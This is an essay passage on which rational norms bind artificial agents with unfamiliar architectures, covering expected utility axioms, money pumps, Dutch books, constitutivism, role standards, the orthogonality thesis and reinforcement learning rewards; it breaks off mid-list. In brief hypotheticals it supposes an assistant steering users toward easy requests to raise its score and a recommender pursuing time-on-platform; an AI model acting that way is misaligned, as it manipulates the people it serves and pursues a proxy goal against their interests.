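# What counts as rational for artificial agents that are not built like human ones

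## The standard picture of a rational agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cares about the results of its actions but is unsure what they will be. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the subject from Blaise Pascal's 1654 letters on how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game, through John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 axioms for choosing between gambles, to Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. Savage's theory also covers cases like that of a cook who doesn't know whether the sixth egg for an omelet is rotten. An "agent" in this literature is any entity that can deliberate and act, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that it is usually an individual person.

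Artificial agents need not be built like people. A program may keep no memory of its earlier choices, run as many copies at once, or rewrite its own goals. An agent's decision architecture is the way it forms beliefs, stores goals, revises both and selects actions. A rational norm is a standard for judging beliefs, preferences or choices as rational or irrational. It is an open question which rational norms hold for every architecture and which hold only for agents built roughly like people. Any answer has to start from the norms of the standard theory.

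### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An agent weakly prefers B to A when it takes B to be at least as desirable as A. It strictly prefers B when it weakly prefers B to A but not A to B, and it is indifferent when it weakly prefers each to the other. Some economists identify preference with choice, so that an agent prefers whatever it picks. Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters in practice for a machine, because its choices are easy to record but its judgements, if it has any, are hard to find.

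A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the more preferred outcome gets the higher number. Such a function always exists if the agent can rank a finite set of outcomes without gaps or cycles, but the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, so averaging them can't show which gamble the agent prefers. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which makes it the higher of the two.

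Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to measure strength of preference by means of lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and its prizes may themselves be lotteries. Their four axioms are conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers B to A, and C to B, it weakly prefers C to A.
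- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some lottery with A and C as its prizes that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent weakly prefers B to A, it also weakly prefers "B with probability p, otherwise C" to "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C and p may be.

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

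Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. To find u(Bangkok), we offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is then worth 0.375, so the traveller must prefer a lottery with a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam, which is worth 0.4.

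Only the relative distances between utilities matter. If we assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4 and every preference would stay the same, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the choices it represents. For the same reason, two agents' utilities have no common scale. Two travellers may have identical numbers even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than Amsterdam and Bangkok.

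The theorem establishes that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, but does not imply that the agent calculates anything. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes realists, for whom utility is a psychological quantity such as strength of desire, from constructivists, for whom it is a convenient summary of preferences. On the constructivist reading, an agent that violates the axioms has no utilities.

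Continuity and independence have both drawn objections. Many people think that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. The same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which is just such a gamble. The trouble with independence is more stubborn. The economist Maurice Allais devised a case, here with 100 numbered tickets of which one wins:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
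|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is certain, and L3 to L4, because both are risky and L3 pays more. No utility function fits both preferences. In each pair, the last 66 tickets pay the same whichever lottery the agent picks, so they cancel. Preferring L2 to L1 means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and preferring L3 to L4 means that it is smaller. Some theorists conclude that these people are irrational. Others redescribe the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as worse than just winning nothing. Lara Buchak has developed a theory with a weaker axiom, under which both preferences are rational.

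### Beliefs and evidence

The cook with the doubtful egg isn't given probabilities, as she would be in a lottery, so she has to supply her own. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences over ordinary acts meet a longer list of axioms, those preferences determine a utility function (up to the choice of scale) and a unique probability function. Theorists usually read the probability function as the agent's degrees of belief, or credences. These credences obey the rules of probability. None is negative, a logical truth gets 1, and when A and B exclude each other, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each.

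The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalization. When an agent learns E, and nothing more, its new probability for H should be its old probability for H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into two steps, setting every possibility that conflicts with E to zero and then scaling up the others until they sum to 1. Its example is the eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the Sun deflecting light as general relativity had predicted. Suppose a physicist had beforehand given 0.2 to the theory being true and the light bending, 0.1 to the theory being false and the light bending anyway, and 0.7 to the theory being false and the light running straight. The observation reduces the 0.7 to zero. The remaining credences sum to 0.3, and dividing each by 0.3 gives 0.67 for the theory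 and 0.33 against it, the same two-to-one ratio as before the eclipse.

The size of the update also depends on how surprising the observation is. If the physicist had given 0.5 to "false, but the light bends anyway" and 0.3 to "false, and the light runs straight", the same observation would have raised the theory's probability only from 0.2 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

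One defence of these norms is that an agent who breaks them can be exploited. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it began with. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 who can become a full professor at $5,000 (contract A), an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each offers a little more prestige for slightly less pay, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. The academic holds A. The dean offers C in exchange for A and $20, then B for C and $20, then A for B and $20. Each trade is an improvement by the academic's own ranking, but after all three the academic has A again and is $60 poorer.

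An academic who foresees the whole sequence can escape. She would accept the trade back to A at the last step, so accepting B means ending up with A minus the payments. She prefers C to that, so she stops after the first trade and keeps C. But the dean can rearrange the offers. He first asks for $20 to settle contract A for good. If she refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if she refuses again, he will offer C. She would take C over A at the last step, so at the middle step she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Her first choice is therefore between B and A minus $20. If her preference for A over B is worth more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Paying is sensible at that point, given her preferences. The fault lies in their cyclic structure, because it would lead her to accept a later offer if she refused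 the first. The book also constructs money pumps against violations of completeness and independence, but for continuity it offers only something close to one.

The corresponding device for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. A bet that pays $100 if A is true is then worth $75 to it, and a bet that pays $100 if A is false is worth $30. If it buys both for $105, it loses $5 whatever happens, because exactly one of them pays. If the two credences summed to less than 1, say 0.60 and 0.30, the bookmaker would buy both bets from the agent for $90 and collect $100. Conversely, if an agent's credences obey the rules of probability, no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains.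 Philosophers have constructed similar arguments for conditionalization, using bets spread over time.

Philosophers disagree about how much these arguments prove. An agent may refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The credences that allow a sure loss would also allow a sure gain if someone offered the same bets the other way round. And losing money seems like the wrong sort of objection to a belief. Defenders reply that the bets only reveal a fault that was already there. Others identify the fault without relying on bets, by showing that such credences are less accurate than they could be. They measure a credence's error by its squared distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A then have a total error of 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if A is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, have total errors of 0.15125 and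 1.05125, so they are closer to the truth in both cases.

### Coherent, reasonable, and neither

All the norms so far are structural requirements, which concern how an agent's attitudes fit together, whatever those attitudes are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) contrasts them with substantive rationality, which means responding to the reasons one has. Someone who believes in astrology or bets her savings on a horse may be coherent but unreasonable. It is incoherent, however, to believe both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A socialist and an anarchist can agree on that even if they disagree about which belief to give up.

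Expected utility theory is therefore permissive about goals. An agent that wants only more dust in the world can satisfy all four axioms. The theory is almost as permissive about starting beliefs. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, an agent that conditionalizes may become either more or less confident that the next raven will be black, depending on its initial credences. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent initial credences. Objective Bayesians also require them to be unbiased, for example by being spread evenly over certain possibilities when nothing favours one of them.

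The line between structure and substance is not perfectly sharp. The academic, if accused of having cyclic preferences, might reply that "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are different outcomes, so there is no cycle. If agents could always split outcomes like this, no pattern of choice would violate transitivity. To prevent this, John Broome and others count outcomes as distinct only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Applying that rule requires a substantive judgement about what it is reasonable to care about. The judgement is mostly uncontroversial for people, but there is less common ground to appeal to for a program, whose goals may depend on any distinction its maker wrote into it.

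An irrational agent violates rational norms that apply to it, whereas an arational thing is not subject to those norms at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the standard example of a toaster, which has no beliefs to be inconsistent. So before we can ask whether an artificial system meets norms of coherence, we have to settle whether it has states such as beliefs and whether those norms apply to them.

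### Judging, designing and predicting

Decision theory has three uses that are easy to confuse. In Thoma's example, a person is deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. She puts the chance that the boat is seaworthy at 50%, and her utilities are 200 for a year aboard without storm damage, 20 for a year with it, and 100 for staying at home. Living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying at home. Someone who uses the theory to judge her choice will call living on the boat rational, even if a storm later wrecks it, and even if she decided by a rule of thumb without doing the calculation.

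A designer must instead decide which procedure an agent should run. Bloom's *Decision theory*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), defines the field in this sense, as the study of "principles and algorithms for making correct decisions". Thoma points out that expected utility could be the right standard for judging choices but a bad method for making them, if agents calculate it poorly and do better with simple heuristics. So a designer who wants an agent's choices to have high expected utility may have good reason to build one that never computes it.

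Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two reasons to predict that artificial agents will behave like utility maximizers. Competition may weed out agents with exploitable preferences, and reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, builds in an objective by scoring actions with a numerical reward. Both reasons are claims about what causes agents to behave this way, and both could fail for a given system without making the axioms a worse standard of rationality.

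Different uses of decision theory can even require incompatible versions of it. Buchak (2009) reviews José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, which discusses a well-known experiment. Participants imagine a disease that threatens 600 people. They tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600, but when the experimenters describe the same options in terms of deaths, they tend to prefer the gamble to 400 certain deaths. A theorist has to count "200 saved" and "400 die" as two options to predict people's choices, but should count them as one to judge those choices. Bermúdez concludes that no single version of decision theory can serve all its purposes, and further that no version can serve even one. Buchak accepts most of the argument for the first conclusion but doubts the second, since an observer can assess features of a choice that the agent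 cannot deliberate about, such as how the agent framed it.

### What the account takes for granted

Much of this theory depends on facts about the agent that the axioms don't state, such as that it has a well-specified goal. Outcomes include everything the agent cares about, so the utility function already settles every trade-off. For a program, someone has to supply that function or a stand-in for it. Levine imagines a content recommender that is meant to benefit its users but is evaluated by how much time they spend on the platform.

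Completeness is an explicit assumption, and it is the axiom many philosophers would give up first. A rational agent probably does not have to be able to rank making two more people literate against letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Rationality may constrain only the comparisons that an agent actually makes.

The theory also places no limit on computation. Levine considers this a serious drawback, since exact conditionalization takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions, from an agent's start to its end) grows exponentially. The theory requires agents to give every logical truth probability 1, even though no general procedure can determine which sentences are logical truths. Someone with no idea whether a difficult sentence is a logical truth might sensibly give it probability 0.5, and would then be open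 to a sure loss if it is one.

Savage's theory works only if the state of the world does not depend on which act the agent chooses. That condition is hard to meet when somebody has predicted the choice, or read the agent's source code, before the agent acts. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two main ways of developing the standard account, disagree about such cases.

The standard picture also makes assumptions about time. An agent that conditionalizes derives today's credences from yesterday's, so it must still have yesterday's credences, or at least the results of using them. The $60 is a loss to the academic only because the same person made all three trades, and it is evidence of incoherence only because that person's preferences stayed fixed. If the academic's tastes had changed between offers, the same payments would reflect three changes of mind rather than incoherence.

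Finally, the theory applies only to things that have beliefs and preferences. We usually take for granted that human beings have them. A program's behaviour alone can't show whether it does, because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many different pairings of a goal with a model of the world. An observer can write down a utility function that fits what the program does even if the program, like a toaster, is neither rational nor irrational.

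## Views on whether rationality depends on how an agent is built

Whether the standard theory's norms bind a program with an unfamiliar architecture depends on what gives those norms authority. The source might be the form of an agent's attitudes, what it takes to be an agent at all, the problem that thinking solves, or what the agent wants or is for. These answers differ greatly on how an agent's construction matters, and they bear on whether a goal can be irrational in itself.

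### Requirements of form

Someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it is incoherent, whether or not medical school is a sensible plan. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Structural Rationality*, the same holds for any other end and means. This suggests an argument that one set of requirements binds every agent:

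1. Whether attitudes fit together depends only on their form, meaning which of them are beliefs, intentions or preferences and how their contents are logically related.
2. Agents of very different construction can have attitudes of the same form.
3. Attitudes that do not fit together are irrational in any agent that has them.
4. So the same structural requirements hold for every agent that has such attitudes.

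Premise 3 needs support, and AI researchers have often turned to money pumps and Dutch books, arguments that an agent with incoherent preferences or beliefs can be exploited for a sure loss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how the field came to treat the expected utility theorems as "coherence theorems" about any rational agent. If rationality requires maximizing expected utility, and intelligence implies rationality, then every sufficiently intelligent machine will act as if it had a utility function. But exploitability can't fully explain irrationality. Someone who believes she ought to stop smoking but doesn't intend to is incoherent, yet a bookmaker has no obvious way to profit from this. The conclusion may also be uninformative, since even a toaster's behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function.

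A more serious problem is that plausible versions of the requirements refer to the agent's abilities. It seems too harsh to call an agent irrational for an inconsistency that only a long proof would reveal, so some philosophers limit the requirement to inconsistencies that the agent recognizes. An agent also shouldn't fill its memory with every trivial consequence of its beliefs, so others require only the consequences that it attends to or cares about. Agents also need time to restore coherence after learning something new, and how much time is reasonable depends on their abilities. An hour's delay might be excusable in a person but not in a program that can check all its beliefs in a second.

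The same requirement can even call for opposite responses from two agents. In the encyclopedia's example, Ava is an environmentalist who believes she ought to extinguish all human life but does not intend to. On one reading, rationality requires her to form the intention. On the other, it only forbids having the belief without the intention, so she can also comply by dropping the belief, which is surely the better course. But if she is psychologically unable to drop it, she can become coherent only by forming the intention. A program whose designers have fixed its goals in code would always be in that position. So even if the requirements are universal, what an agent must do to satisfy them depends on which of its attitudes it can revise.

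Coherence needs its own defence, because we already have reasons to believe what the evidence supports and to do what is worth doing. The defence has to explain why anyone should also care whether her attitudes fit together.

### Requirements that come with being an agent

Constitutivists answer that an agent can't opt out of the requirements, because following them is part of what makes it an agent. Take a man who says he intends to go shopping, knows that he must get on his bike now if he is to go, and does not intend to get on it. If he is fully aware of all this and has no tendency to change anything, we may doubt that he ever intended to go shopping. The argument runs roughly as follows:

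1. A state counts as an intention only if the agent tends either to take the means it believes necessary or to give the intention up. Similar tendencies are part of what makes something a belief or a preference.
2. Being an agent involves having such states.
3. So every agent is subject to the corresponding requirements.
4. No agent can step outside agency to ask whether to comply.
5. So the requirements bind every agent, whatever else it wants.

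Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, criticizes constitutivism but grants that its attractions include the promise of requirements that hold for all agents. It would also explain the difference between an irrational program and an arational one. On this view, a program that sometimes neglects the means to its ends is irrational, whereas one with no tendency to take them has no ends and is arational, like a toaster. The view requires only a tendency because if agency required perfect compliance, no agent could be irrational. Even this requirement is awkward for some people who reject classical logic and believe certain contradictions without any tendency to revise them, since it would be odd to conclude that they don't hold those beliefs.

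The best-known objection targets the fourth premise. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess, and the rules don't supply that reason. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argues that the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim that the constitutivist says is essential to agency. If we tell the shmagent that it can't count as an agent without that aim, it can answer, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent." To persuade it, we would have to show that it has a reason to be an agent, and the rules of agency can't give that reason to a being they don't yet bind.

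Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that the comparison with chess breaks down. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether the game is worth playing, but someone who considers whether agency is worthwhile is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even a person contemplating suicide is asking whether there is good enough reason for it, and would have to take suitable means to carry it out. So a shmagent that argues with us is already taking part in the practice it says it doesn't care about. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* denies that the shmagent's question matters, because the nature of agency might give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

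Ferrero's reply works against a shmagent that takes part in the argument, so Leffler turns to beings that were never agents. They might be as sophisticated as we are and lack only the feature from which the constitutivist derives the requirements of rationality. They don't contradict themselves, since they have no agency to escape from. If we still think they ought to take the means to their ends, that requirement can't come from the missing feature. Ferrero accepts that such beings are possible and says human animals need not be rational agents either.

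For people, having states that only resemble intentions is a remote possibility, but an engineer might have to choose between building a program with intentions and building one with such states. The engineer can't avoid being an agent when asking which to build, but that doesn't show that the program must be one. Constitutivism may still be right that whatever has beliefs and intentions is subject to norms of coherence, but it doesn't guarantee that a capable machine will have beliefs and intentions.

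### Human know-how and the design problem

Pollock's *Rational Cognition* starts from the view that people know how to reason in much the same way as they know how to ride a bicycle or speak their native language. They usually can't state the rules and often break them, but they can tell when something has gone wrong. They could not be reasoning by consulting explicit rules, because applying a rule takes reasoning, which would require a further rule, and so on without end. On this view, a philosopher's intuition that an inference is irrational is like a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical. Theories of rationality based on such intuitions describe what people know how to do, which differs from what they actually do.

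In one of Pollock's examples, two playing cards lie face down, one with a red back and one with a black back, and two lie face up, a spade and a diamond. When psychologists ask which cards one must turn over to test whether all the red-backed cards are diamonds, most people choose the red back and the diamond. They should choose the spade instead of the diamond, because a red-backed spade would refute the hypothesis and a black-backed diamond would not. People see their mistake when somebody explains it, and Pollock infers that they knew how to reason correctly all along and only performed badly.

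If rational norms describe human know-how, they are contingent, just as English grammar is. They also can't include a rule that no human can follow. On these grounds, Pollock rejects the rule that an agent should consider every possible action and pick the one with the highest expected utility, since there are infinitely many possible actions. At best, such a rule describes the conclusion ideal reasoning would reach.

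Pollock's argument for a wider standard uses two rules of logic. Modus ponens, which people find natural, lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. Modus tollens lets us infer not-P from "if P then Q" and not-Q. According to Pollock, people can learn modus tollens but do not have it built in.

1. Human rational norms describe the know-how that human beings happen to have, which does not include modus tollens as a basic rule.
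2. An artificial agent exactly like us, except that it also had modus tollens built in, would not conform exactly to human norms, but we would not call its reasoning irrational.
3. So an agent can depart from human norms without being irrational.
4. A standard for agents in general must therefore come from something they share, and what they share is the problem that cognition solves.

Pollock calls this wider standard generic rationality. It applies to any agent that has beliefs about its surroundings, likes or dislikes them, and acts to make the world more to its liking. We can assess such an agent's architecture by how well it achieves its design goal. For an animal, the goal might be survival or the spread of its genes. A robot built for suicide attacks has neither goal, and Pollock concludes that no design goal is privileged. Yet he thinks many design goals are best served by the same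 features in a complex, uncooperative environment. He lists sophisticated mental representation, deductive reasoning, "defeasible" reasoning (which draws conclusions that new information may overturn) and long-range planning.

The attack robot is a good test of this claim. Suppose it has to cross a hundred miles of unfamiliar country to reach its target. It must represent the terrain, change its route when a bridge is down, and keep itself in working order on the way. A migrating animal needs all of these abilities too. The two differ only on arrival, when the robot must destroy itself. The case therefore supports Pollock's claim to some extent, although it also shows that self-preservation is part of generic rationality only as a means. However, much depends on the environment. If the robot's makers launched it from a mile away, with a clear path to a fixed target, a simple guidance mechanism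 might do as well as a planner and cost less. Pollock says only that agents in hard environments will "probably work better" with the features on his list.

The list also consists of abilities rather than norms, so an agent could have all of them and still have cyclic preferences. Some norms do seem to follow from the design problem. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves halfway between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Freezing like this rarely serves an agent's goals, whatever they are, so the agent should pick an option at random. But when the choice is between beliefs, such as when one trusted friend says that it is raining and another says that it isn't, Pollock thinks we should suspend judgement rather than pick at random.

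Accuracy is harder to derive from the design problem. Pollock points out that true beliefs are valuable to an agent only as far as they help it act, and that nobody should use quantum mechanics to cross a lawn. A design goal may even favour false beliefs. An attack robot that cared about its own survival might carry out its mission more reliably if it overestimated its chances of coming back. Its makers would call the design a success, but the robot would be irrational, because it would believe something against its evidence. Pollock's approach needs some way to decide which standard applies when the design goal conflicts with rationality.

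### Machines that people have to reason with

Part of Pollock's answer in *Rational cognition in Oscar* (1999) is that the standard depends on the kind of agent. He distinguishes anthropomorphic agents, which help people make decisions and process information, from goal-oriented agents, which carry out narrowly defined tasks. An attack robot is goal-oriented, and how it reasons matters little if it gets the job done. A program that advises a doctor is anthropomorphic, and its conclusions have to be rational by human standards. Pollock doubts that anyone could measure the adviser's success if it were treated as a goal-oriented agent whose goal is to reason well. Even if someone could, the measure would not explain what rationality is, because assessing the agent's individual decisions and conclusions would already require a standard of rationality.

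Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that when we want a machine to be rational, we want it to "reason as we do rather than as we ought". When psychologists or philosophers call a person's reasoning irrational, they compare it with a standard that people often miss. "Rational" is still a normative term when applied to a machine, but the target it sets is how people actually reason. One reason they give is that people can work with a machine only if they can understand it. Another is that people would find an almost-human machine eerie if it never made human errors. Such a machine would probably also fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

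In the card problem, Pollock's anthropomorphic agent should turn over the red back and the spade, because people recognize that answer as correct. For Besold and Uckelman, however, an agent that never made the usual mistake would not be reasoning in a human-like way. That seems the wrong standard for a program that gives advice. A doctor needs to be able to follow the program's reasoning, but this doesn't require the program to share the doctor's errors. The argument from eeriness is weak too, since Besold and Uckelman note that experiments on the effect have had inconsistent results. They also exempt pocket calculators and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner, so their standard applies only to machines that somebody already wants to be human-like.

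Besold and Uckelman give another reason for rejecting utility maximization as the standard of rationality. They argue that judging conduct by how much utility it produces is an ethical judgement, so we should call agents that maximize utility "ethical" rather than "rational". This confuses two senses of utility. Utilitarians use the word to mean everyone's wellbeing, but a decision theorist's utility function represents whatever the agent prefers. An agent that wants only more dust can maximize its utility without doing anything ethical.

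### Requirements that depend on what the agent wants

Decision theorists usually present their subject as a theory of instrumental rationality, which means taking the best means to one's ends. On the view associated with David Hume, practical rationality is nothing more than this. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that this view leads to a more permissive theory than the orthodox one. Her argument is easiest to follow using the 1955 case of an academic who had cyclic preferences among three contracts and paid $60 to end up with the one she began with.

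1. To justify a requirement instrumentally, we must show that breaking it frustrates the agent's ends.
2. The academic's preferences among contracts are the wrong place to look for those ends, since by those preferences every trade was an improvement. Her loss shows up only when we consider more basic desires, such as her desire for money.
3. She can satisfy those desires without giving up her cyclic preferences. She can refuse the last trade even though she prefers what the dean is offering, or change her ranking for the occasion.
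4. Both of these escapes make her choices unstable, and instability frustrates her ends only if she wants her dispositions to choose to be stable over time and from one context to another.
5. So the ban on cyclic preferences binds only agents who want such stability.

Thoma argues similarly about choice under uncertainty, where the orthodox theory requires an agent to disregard whatever its options have in common. Thus two agents with the same cyclic preferences could differ in how rational they are because one wants to be steady and the other doesn't.

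This may excuse few agents with long-term goals. Even those that don't desire stability for its own sake may have reason to keep a stable ranking, because an agent that keeps changing its ranking will find it hard to plan around its own later choices. The argument also relies on a particular architecture. The academic ranks contracts the way she does because she wants pay and prestige, so we can judge her ranking by those desires. A program that stored only a ranking would have no deeper desires for a money pump to frustrate, and on Thoma's account it is unclear what would be wrong with its choosing in cycles.

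### Requirements that depend on what the agent is for

Hitchcock objects, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, that Pollock's model of practical reasoning is solipsistic, egoistic and unsocial. The same complaint applies to much of decision theory, which considers one agent and its preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start instead from the place that people give an AI system among themselves:

1. Expected utility theory tells an agent how to pursue its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable.
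2. Copying the preferences of a user does not solve this problem, because those preferences change over time, conflict from one context to another, and may themselves be unacceptable.
3. People already have standards for particular roles, such as what makes someone a good assistant.
4. So an AI system should meet the standards of its role, and the people it affects should agree on what those are.

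Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't presume to know what the user wants. It recognizes that some choices are hard and helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already apply such standards under another name. When companies train language models on human feedback, the raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than report their own preferences.

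By these standards, coherence can be a defect. Suppose an assistant scores 10 for each easy request it fulfils and 4 for each hard one, and prefers whatever gives it the highest total. Because its preferences have no gaps or cycles, it has an incentive to steer users towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest deliberately violating completeness by giving such a system complete preferences within any fixed sequence of tasks but none between different sequences. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it gets.

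Role standards may not be standards of rationality. A forger's assistant, for example, can be excellent at the job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave it to negotiation to exclude such roles, but then the standard comes from ethics and politics rather than from the agent's reasoning. It seems better to treat role standards as substantive norms, which can apply alongside structural ones. An assistant that intends to help and knows what helping requires, but does not do it, is a bad assistant and is also incoherent.

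### Whether a goal can be irrational in itself

The structural norms don't exclude any goal by its content. Some constitutivists hope to show that some goals are excluded, notably Christine Korsgaard, who tries to derive Kant's moral law from the nature of agency. Derek Parfit argued more directly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some concerns are irrational whatever else the agent wants. His example is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about time, and he knows that he will be the one who suffers. Parfit argues that the man's preference is irrational because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

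Sharon Street replied in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, that we can imagine this man in two ways. In one, his indifference ends at midnight, when Tuesday arrives. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that his earlier and later selves then effectively work against each other. On Monday he might pay $20 to exchange a mild operation on Wednesday for an agonizing one on Tuesday, and a few hours later offer everything he has to change it back. Something is clearly wrong with him, but the conflict between his choices is enough to explain it without finding fault with his goal.

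In the other version, the man remains indifferent all through Tuesday, even on the operating table, so he has no conflict to resolve. Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on its own evaluative attitudes, and she accepts that this man therefore has no reason to avoid the pain. She suggests that when we imagine him in full, he seems very strange and unlike us rather than mistaken. A defender of Parfit can object that a pain nobody minds isn't agony, so Street has changed the example. If the man instead hates the pain while it lasts but stands by his choice, the disagreement is about whether the awfulness of a pain is a reason to avoid it even when doing so goes against the person's considered preferences.

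A human who is indifferent to harm on Tuesdays may never have existed, but a programmer could write a similar agent in a few lines of code, with a utility function that subtracts a point for each unit of damage on every day except Tuesday. Its preferences could satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A method of searching for good plans can rank them by one goal as easily as by another. Exceptions include an agent whose final goal is to be stupid, which would lose its intelligence if it succeeded.

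In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom notes that his thesis is compatible with Parfit's view. If Parfit is right, an agent that doesn't care about its pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, but it may still be extremely good at arranging for all its pain to fall on those days. Some critics of the thesis believe that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth pursuing and pursue it. Their view assumes both that there are facts about what is worth pursuing and that no agent could recognize them without being motivated by them. Parfit's argument supports at most the claim that such facts exist.

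## An agent whose goal is given as a reward signal

In the standard account, an agent already has preferences, and a theorist works out its utilities from them. In reinforcement learning, a designer instead starts by writing a rule that assigns numerical rewards to the agent's behaviour. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent by trial and error until it earns high rewards. The goals such an agent can have depend on what rewards can express. Whether those goals belong to the agent or only to its designer is a separate question.

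### States, rewards and returns

A state describes everything about the agent's situation that is relevant to what happens next. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the future depends on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A Markov reward function likewise computes each reward from the current step alone.

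The return is the total reward along a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a policy is its expected return from the starting state. Suppose a robot can deliver a small parcel now for a reward of 6, or carry a large one for two more steps and then receive 10. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the large parcel is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the robot should carry it. If γ is 0.7, the large parcel is worth only 4.9, and the robot should deliver the small one. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, even though designers often treat it as a technical setting.

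The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't represent an agent that is unable to compare some outcomes, because rewards are single numbers, which can always be compared.

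### What a utility function can be about

The return is a utility function over trajectories, though one of a special form. A utility function can also range over states or observations, and the choice makes a great difference to what the agent will do. Consider three ways to write down the goal of a cleaning robot:

- Over states: the robot's utility is the cleanliness of the floor at the end of the day. It is then indifferent between cleaning quietly and chasing the cat around all afternoon, if both leave the house in the same condition.
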